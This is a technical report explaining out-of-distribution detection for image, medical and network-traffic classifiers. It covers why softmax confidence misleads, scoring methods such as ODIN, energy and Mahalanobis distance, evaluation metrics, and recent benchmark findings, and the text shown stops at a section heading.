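# Out-of-distribution detection in aerospace, medicine and cyber-security

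## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and why networks misjudge it

In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the examples a model was trained on. It is needed because neural networks compute an answer for any input of the right format. For example, a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs also returns a value for a picture of a pizza (Miani, 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*). An OOD detector adds a second number, the OOD score, so that the surrounding system can decline to act on the network's answer for the pizza. Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces the work on deep networks back only to about 2016.

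In an aircraft, a network might take images from a forward camera as input and find the runway in them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a detector for clear daylight, without fog or rain. If fog comes in during the approach, the network still processes the camera's images.

A hospital routing error might send a chest X-ray to a model for retinal photographs. *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* describes the standard design, which gives a probability to each disease in the training set and outputs the most probable one as the diagnosis. Such a model would diagnose an eye disease from the X-ray. The X-ray is a valid sample, but for a different task. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) makes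 the same point about a bird shown to a network that classifies cats and dogs.

In cyber-security, the input might be a network flow, a summary record of the traffic between two computers (duration, byte counts, ports). A classifier sorts flows into ordinary traffic and the known types of attack. It has to assign a new type of attack to one of those classes too, quite possibly ordinary traffic.

In aerospace, medicine and cyber-security, errors have serious consequences and the cases that matter most are rare in any training set. The designer also does not control the inputs, which depend on things like weather, referral habits and attackers.

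### From an input to a probability

A network processes an input in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list the rectified linear unit (ReLU) among the most popular choices: it leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The values in the last layer before the output are the features, a list of numbers that summarises the input. A final weighted sum turns the features into one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

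$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a retinal model has the classes diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and healthy, and an image produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Because the sum includes only the known classes, their probabilities add up to 100% for every input, and the model has no output that means "none of these".

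Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and uses only the differences between them, so −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. An image with weak evidence for every class can therefore receive the same 93.6% as one with strong evidence for retinopathy. The closest the network can come to abstaining is to give each class a third, but that is also the correct output for a real retinal photograph on the borderline between diagnoses. Developers can add an "other" class, but someone then has to supply examples of everything else.

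In practice, classifiers rarely split probability evenly among classes. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on ordinary test images for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports results for unfamiliar images too. Its conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an average top probability of 97.98% on its own test images, 84.22% on photographs of house numbers and 87.45% on uniform noise. A classifier for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaged 92.17% on one type of noise image, more than its 82.96% on real test images. However, the paper's classifier of handwritten digits averaged 10.95% on that type of noise, close to the lowest value possible with ten classes. Overconfidence is therefore common but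 not uniform, and the gap between 98% and 84% gives some information about whether an image is familiar.

### Why confidence does not fade with distance

A network's probabilities need not level out as inputs become stranger if those inputs share something with the training data. This is because training rewards only features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier of cars and trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the features that separate trucks from cars also match something in the dog. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of the cats. The training set contained no dogs, so the network had not been trained to find features that distinguish them from cats.

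*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that gives a more general reason why networks misjudge inputs far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the network is $f(x) = Vx + a$, a matrix times the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and never leave.

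From that point on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row in $V$. Every logit is now a straight line in $\alpha$. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead, its lead grows without limit, and its probability tends to one:

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_k,\,x\rangle + a_l - a_k}} \longrightarrow 1$$

For example, if there are two classes, no constant terms, and one class's logit gains a lead of 0.5 over the other's per unit of $\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. The derivation does not depend on what the input shows. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce.

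Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up random noise images until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Pixels have a maximum value, so most of the scaled images were not valid, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But after they brought the pixel values back into the permitted range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem would apply more directly to byte counts and durations in a network traffic flow, which have no natural maximum, unless engineers clip or rescale them.

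The growth comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network, whose outputs shrink toward zero with distance from stored training points, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

### Kinds of shift

The training distribution is the statistical source of the training examples. An in-distribution input comes from that same source, and an OOD input comes from a different one. Researchers only have a sample of the distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, even say that the training examples are the only unambiguously in-distribution inputs. By convention, researchers also count test images from the same dataset as in-distribution.

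Under covariate shift, the appearance of inputs changes while the correct labels stay the same, so $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Fog over a runway causes this kind of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes: a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit, and a car designed for American roads and exported to Britain.

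In semantic shift, the input shows something the model has no correct label for, such as a new disease or a new family of attacks. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that a model should make no prediction in this case. Hodge and colleagues include another change in the same category, which they call concept shift: the definition of a label changes while the inputs stay the same. If a medical society redefines a disease, the scans look the same as before, so a detector that examines only the scans cannot flag the change.

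How much covariate shift makes an input OOD is a matter of choice. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious cutoff. Some researchers set no cutoff at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution as long as "dog" is among the known classes, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule. Under this rule, a detector that rejects the image is wrong, although studies that use blur to test detection would count the rejection as a success. In this report, the blurry image is OOD whether or not a system should reject it.

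Researchers also separate near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far OOD inputs, which do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects (bottles, apples) as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For a retinal model, a chest X-ray is far and a retinal photograph of a disease outside its categories is near. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, however, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" then means "hard for current detectors", and a finding that detectors struggle with near inputs partly follows from the definition.

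### Operating conditions, training data and model scope

Engineers usually start from a different boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the written set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as daylight, a range of approach angles or a type of scanner. Hodge and colleagues relate this boundary to the model in a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, holds everything the world could present. W contains the ODD, labelled C, which in turn contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned. M has gaps, labelled B.

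Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese sign lies in W but outside C. A rare European sign lies in C but may fall outside M because it appears in only a few training images. A sign may also fall in a gap B because the developers tuned the training settings for the best overall result and the model failed to learn that sign. All three cases look the same on the road, because the detector gets a sign wrong each time, but the remedies differ (restrict where the car drives, collect more images, change the training). If a car must drive anywhere, C equals W, so there is no outer margin.

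The region on which a model is actually correct has its own name, the model scope. Guérin and colleagues define it for a model $f$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. The ODD is a document, the training distribution belongs to a dataset, and the model scope belongs to one particular network: retrain it and the scope changes.

A single runway image can show how these come apart. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, against the geometric part of their ODD, which among other things limits the distance to the runway to three nautical miles and the roll of the aircraft to ten degrees. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, complied. Take one of the other 4,344. It lies outside the ODD. For a network that learned from the full dataset it lies inside the training distribution. If that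 network draws the box around the runway correctly, the image lies inside the model scope as well. (Dario and colleagues removed these images before training their own detector.)

Familiar inputs can fall outside the scope, too. The network in the brightness experiment misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. Guérin and colleagues simulated a flawless OOD detector, which was possible because they knew where each test image came from. On test sets with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and it did worse on covariate shifts and deliberately manipulated images. These results are a strong reason to judge detectors by the errors they catch, but the training distribution still matters. Checking whether an input is in scope requires the true answer, which is not available at the moment of use, so a monitor has to rely on some indirect sign.

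Researchers define model scope differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its prediction should rest. An input that the network answered correctly by luck would therefore be out of scope, but it would be in scope under the definition from Guérin and colleagues, which this report uses.

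### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the input is familiar. The table shows ten inputs to the retinal model, with invented values. The score here is the highest softmax probability, so a high score means the detector treats the input as familiar.

| Score | Input | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | retinal photograph | in-distribution |
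| 0.97 | retinal photograph | in-distribution |
| 0.95 | retinal photograph | in-distribution |
| 0.93 | retinal photograph, unlisted disease | OOD |
| 0.90 | retinal photograph | in-distribution |
| 0.88 | retinal photograph | in-distribution |
| 0.70 | cross-sectional scan of the retina | OOD |
| 0.60 | retinal photograph, borderline case | in-distribution |
| 0.55 | chest X-ray | OOD |
| 0.40 | holiday snapshot | OOD |

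With a threshold of 0.80, the detector accepts five of the six in-distribution photographs and rejects the borderline case, which is a false alarm. It also accepts the unlisted disease.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how good the ranking is without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input ranks as less familiar than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six in-distribution and four OOD inputs make 24 pairs. The unlisted disease ranks below three of the six photographs, the cross-sectional scan below five, and the X-ray and the snapshot below all six. The ranking is therefore correct for 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

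FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only six photographs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.60. The unlisted disease and the cross-sectional scan then pass too, and FPR95 is 50%. This result depends heavily on the one borderline photograph. If it had scored 0.85, FPR95 would have halved to 25%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 0.83 to 0.875.

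A detector can score fairly well on AUROC but poorly on FPR95. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850 but the FPR95 was 78.3%, meaning that a threshold accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted nearly four in five house numbers as familiar.

Published FPR95 values also depend on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example with the borderline photograph at 0.85, their convention gives 50%, while the one used here gives 25%.

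## Scores taken from the trained network

The retinal example's OOD score was the highest softmax probability, which the network already computes for every prediction. Many later detectors also leave the trained network unchanged and compute a score from its logits or features. Researchers call them post-hoc detectors. Developers can add one to an existing model without retraining it or changing its accuracy.

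### Scores from the logits

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A high score indicates a familiar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still describes the score as a baseline that is not easy to beat.

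The score works because badly inflated probabilities can still rank inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the AUROC was 0.90. A CIFAR-10 classifier separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Material closer to the training data was harder to detect. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, separated newspaper words from words in weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

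ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes this score in two ways. It first divides all logits by a temperature $T$:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In one of their experiments $T$ was 1000. At such a temperature the exponentials are almost linear, and with $K$ classes and an average logit $\bar z$ the top probability is roughly

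$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

When $T$ is large, the ranking depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits, whereas at $T = 1$ it depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the next-largest ones.

ODIN's other change is to the image. It moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, and then scores the altered image:

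$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k S_k(x;T)\big)$$

A high score again means that the input is familiar to the network. Liang and colleagues found that the alteration tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores. The method requires a backward pass through the network to find the direction of the alteration and a second forward pass to score the altered image.

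For one CIFAR-10 network and small crops from other photographs, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a CIFAR-100 network and shrunken versions of the same photographs, it cut FPR95 from 82.2% to 44.3%. However, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a different $\varepsilon$ for every test set, and proposes a search that uses only in-distribution images. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems to matter little, but their main results come from tuning and testing on the same kind of image.

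The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, has nothing to tune in its simplest form:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A low energy means the input is familiar. Take two inputs to a network with three classes, one with logits (8, 2, 1) and one with (4, −2, −3). In both, the top logit leads the others by 6 and 7, so the top probability is $1/(1+e^{-6}+e^{-7}) = 0.997$. The energies are about −8.0 and −4.0, so a threshold on energy can accept the first input and reject the second, which no threshold on the softmax probability can do. ODIN's temperature doesn't separate them either, because dividing by $T$ leaves the gaps between the logits equal for both inputs.

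In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Using energy instead of top probability lowered the average FPR95 across six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on images of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

The case for the energy score is mainly experimental. Its proponents argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples, so low energy should go with a high density of training data. But the training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 4 to every logit does not change it, and training does not directly control the level that energy measures. Energy can also have the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for softmax. If an input moves outward along a ray and its top logit keeps growing,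 its energy keeps falling and it looks more and more familiar.

A simpler score is the largest logit alone. In the example it was 8 and 4, almost the same as the energy with its sign reversed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that it performs much like the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 but can do substantially better on ImageNet. One plausible reason is that ImageNet has many similar classes. Given a clear photograph of a dog, the network may split the probability among several breeds, which lowers the top probability but leaves the top logit high.

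### Distances between features

Other detectors skip the logits and ask how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread of the data. The developer runs the training set through the network once and records the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around those averages. An input with features $h$ then gets the score

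$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

A score near zero means the input is familiar, and a large negative score means it is unfamiliar. Suppose there are two features, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.01. An input that differs from the class average by 1 in only the first feature scores $-1$. If it differs by 1 in the second feature instead, which varies much less, it scores $-100$.

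The original algorithm alters the input much as ODIN does, computes such a score at several layers, and combines the scores using weights from a logistic regression. Fitting those weights requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Many later studies use only the last layer of features, so they do not need both kinds of example.

The method initially gave unstable results on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that a later variant, Mahalanobis++, solved much of this instability by scaling every feature vector to the same length before fitting the averages and the covariance. They take this as a sign that the principle was sound but the raw features did not suit it.

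The nearest-neighbour score, from 2022, drops the assumption that each class forms one cloud around an average. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score is the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

A high value means the input is unfamiliar. Using the $k$-th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single odd training example from giving an unfamiliar input a low value.

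Distance-based scores have an advantage on inputs far from the training data. As an input moves outward along a ray, a ReLU network's features usually grow, like its logits, so the distance to every class average also grows and the detector flags the input. Scaling the features to a fixed length removes this advantage.

The methods also differ in what they cost:

| Score | Year | High value means | Preparation | Extra work per input |
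|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2016 | familiar | none | none |
| ODIN | 2017 | familiar | choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ | one backward and one forward pass |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 2018 | familiar | one pass over the training set | one distance per class |
| Energy | 2020 | unfamiliar | none | one sum over the logits |
| Nearest neighbour | 2022 | unfamiliar | one pass, then store the features | a search through the stored features |

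The Mahalanobis method stores about 6 million numbers for a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A nearest-neighbour detector that keeps every training example stores 2.6 billion. This difference matters more on an aircraft computer than in a data centre.

### Disagreement between models

A single network's confidence in its answer partly reflects chance events in training. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. If the members agree on the training data but disagree about a new input, the training data probably did not determine the answer for that input.

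Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, makes this precise. For members with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the uncertainty within each member's own prediction, for example about a borderline diagnosis. The epistemic part, $I$, measures how much the members' predictions differ, and a high value indicates an unfamiliar input. If two members both give 50% to each of two diseases, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 99% to the first disease and the other gives 99% to the second, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is epistemic.

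An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training of a single network and five times the computing per input. Monte Carlo dropout needs less training because it uses only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If it is left on afterwards, the network gives slightly different answers on each pass, and the developer can measure their spread.

The starting point of training can noticeably change how well a network detects out-of-distribution inputs. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares separately trained copies of the same ResNet-50. With one detector, the AUROC on images of textures was 0.855 for one copy and 0.745 for another. A published result for a single network therefore depends partly on chance, and an ensemble helps to average out this variation.

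Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty concerns the class labels, and that more training data reduces it even though OOD inputs can still occur. They trained a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training examples, the uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, until detection was close to a single network's. The experiment covers only the last layer, where enough data determines the weights. A whole network may have many possible weight settings whose predictions agree on the training distribution but differ elsewhere, so the result is weaker evidence against full ensembles.

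### Encoders trained on web-scale data

If a classifier of cars and trucks lacks the features that distinguish a dog, a developer can take features from a model trained on a much wider range of images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image encoders, networks that turn an image into features. They were trained without labels on about 142 million and 1.7 billion images, respectively. The developer can keep the encoder fixed, train a single linear layer on top for the task, and apply any of the scores above.

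Larger and more broadly trained models detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Li and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, FPR95 was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2.

However, "not trained on" has no clear meaning for such models. A network may first learn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with some 21,000 classes, and then from the standard 1,000 classes. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so they are OOD relative to the second round of training but in-distribution relative to the first. Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC for networks trained this way, at almost the same accuracy on the 1,000 classes. Part of the jump presumably comes from the networks having already seen the "unknown" images. For encoders trained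 on much of the public web, checking whether the training data included a test image or a near copy of it is often impractical. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore poor evidence that such an encoder will detect a new disease or a new sensor fault, of which the web has no pictures.

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in the same feature space, so a developer can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on the task. An image is then OOD if it shows nothing on the list of permitted labels. This definition is useful because the list remains well defined even when the training data are not.

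The detector can also use a second list, of names that are not classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, test a score of this type called NegLabel:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$$

The $t_c$ are the class names, the $\hat t_m$ are the extra names, and $\cos$ measures how well image and text match. The detector treats an image with a high score as familiar. Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, matches the class "electric ray" at 0.30 (the match values here are invented). If "Denison barb" is on the extra list and matches at 0.32, the score is $1/(1+e^{2}) = 0.12$ and the detector rejects the image. If the closest extra name is "stapler" at 0.15, the score is practically 1 and the detector accepts it. The method depends on someone guessing the right extra names in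 advance.

### The objection of Li and colleagues

In July 2025, Li and colleagues argued that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A feature distance measures how unusual the network's representation of the input is, and a logit score measures how uncertain the network is about which of its labels applies. In their view, no adjustment to the formulas can correct this mismatch.

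Their simplest demonstration is the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks mentioned earlier. It was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In a similar test with the logits, a small network for cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about real trucks. Two or three classes are an extreme case, because a network can tell them apart using very few features.

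For this, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from both in-distribution and OOD features, information no real detector has. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, and it was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest DINOv2 model. However, the oracle can only draw a flat boundary in feature space, and a curved one might separate the groups better.

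The other part of the error occurs because irrelevant features obscure those that distinguish in-distribution from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the combined in-distribution and OOD features vary, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers (a newer type of image network).

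A deployed detector cannot use this method, because finding the directions required OOD data. It also cannot rely on directions found with a different OOD set. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD clearly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it shows that the best way to measure distance depends on what the unknown inputs are.

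Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried a version that keeps only the main directions of the training features and so needs no OOD data. With convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the improved score was not among the leading detectors. Evidently, some irrelevant directions can be removed without knowing the outliers, but not enough to match the best scores.

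Logit scores fail when a network has low confidence on in-distribution images or high confidence on out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. Networks had such high confidence on out-of-distribution images of striped textures that detection was close to chance.

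An independent study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), supports this. It split the in-distribution images into those that a network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from the correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from the misclassified images with an AUROC of only 0.677. The nearest-neighbour score achieved 0.891 and 0.840 respectively. A developer who wants to catch the network's own errors may see this as a strength of the softmax score, which separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.632 for the nearest-neighbour score.

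One of Li and colleagues' examples is weaker evidence against the logit scores than it appears. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on SNLI, a similar dataset whose sentences come from image captions. The logit scores accepted at least 95% of SNLI as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and it may be right to accept the sentences if the model still answers correctly.

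### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The scores do well on many test sets, which they would not do if they measured the wrong thing entirely. In the most recent broad comparison, from September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight on ImageNet, with the best detector for each test set and measure.

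| OOD images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO, checked by hand for ImageNet objects | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB, hard part | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These numbers are optimistic because choosing the best of 21 detectors requires the test results. Seven different detectors came first on at least one of the 15 sets in the full comparison, and nobody can know in advance which will do best on new inputs. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so its training data probably included many of the test images. Some of the older sets, however, lower the scores, because they contain objects that do belong to ImageNet's classes and a detector loses points for correctly accepting them.

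Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest set, was made for the study from 655 mislabelled images in the ImageNet validation set. One, for example, shows a Denison barb but was labelled as an electric ray. Annotators admitted an image only if they could name the object and agreed that it lay outside all thousand ImageNet classes. The images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes, so a detector cannot rely on differences in cropping or image quality. The selection also favours difficult images, because people had already mistaken every one for a member of a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class.

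On this set, the best result for any of the eight classifiers was an FPR95 of 64.4%, from DINOv3 with a variant of Mahalanobis++. The ResNet-50 reached 80.2%. DINOv3 is much larger and was trained on far more data, but it still accepted nearly two thirds of these look-alikes.

Vision-language models did somewhat better, in a way that supports Li and colleagues. Eight such models had an average FPR95 of 77.8% when they used the class names alone. Adding dictionary words chosen to be unlike any class lowered it to 74.6%. A language model then generated 20 close relatives for each class, about 19,600 names in all, and the average fell to 58.6%. With the true names of the objects in the test set, it was 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. As with the feature directions, the network held most of the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar images, but lacked information about which outliers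 to expect.

These results suggest that the scores work well when unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in features that the network learned anyway, as plants differ from most ImageNet classes, but work badly on close relatives of known classes. This conclusion is narrower than the title of Li and colleagues' paper. Older results show the same pattern. In the 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, energy on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.895 for far OOD images and 0.759 for near ones. ReAct, a 2021 method that clips unusually large feature values before computing the score, raised the AUROC to 0.937 for far images but only to 0.774 for near ones.

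### How rankings change with the training recipe

Most comparisons of detectors use networks trained in one standard way, although developers now have many training methods that improve accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues trained 56 networks, varying only the training method and keeping the ResNet-50 design and ImageNet data fixed. They tested 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD datasets.

Contrary to a common assumption, detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. Beyond that, detection got slightly worse on average as accuracy rose. The correlation was weak (−0.08), but some individual detectors got considerably worse. Krumpl and colleagues point to techniques such as MixUp, which trains the network on blends of two images. These techniques narrow the range of the largest logits and bring the features closer together,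 so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

They also found that the kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than the choice of network or detector alone. How detectors rank on one network is therefore a weak guide to how they will rank on another.

SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank across the 56 networks. But both SCALE and ReAct were at or near their best on the standard network and much less reliable on others. Both rely on patterns of large feature values that newer training recipes change. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics of the activations in many layers, ranked second on average, and its AUROC was only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the standard one. For networks with unusual or heavily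 regularised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM. Their main results cover a single architecture.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the architecture. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit did best for near OOD images, while scores based on distances to class averages or decision boundaries did better as the images became less similar to the training data. This pattern disappeared on fine-tuned vision transformers, where the leading scores often measured how much of an input's feature list falls outside the main directions of the training features. Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the leading group on small images but was the most frequent winner on ImageNet.

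Without using any OOD data, they then tried to predict which detectors would suit a network from the geometry of its training features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They fitted the predictor on one family of convolutional networks and applied it to another. The best detector on the predicted shortlist closed 55 to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available detector. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so for those networks developers still have to compare detectors on outliers they choose themselves.

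## Scores from models of the inputs themselves

An unfamiliar input may not stand out in a classifier's logits or features, so other detectors ignore the classifier and work from the inputs alone. They need no labels, and a developer can retrain the classifier without changing these detectors. They range from simple measurements, such as the brightness of an image, to methods that use a large model to check whether a scene contains anything unusual.

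### Measured properties of an image

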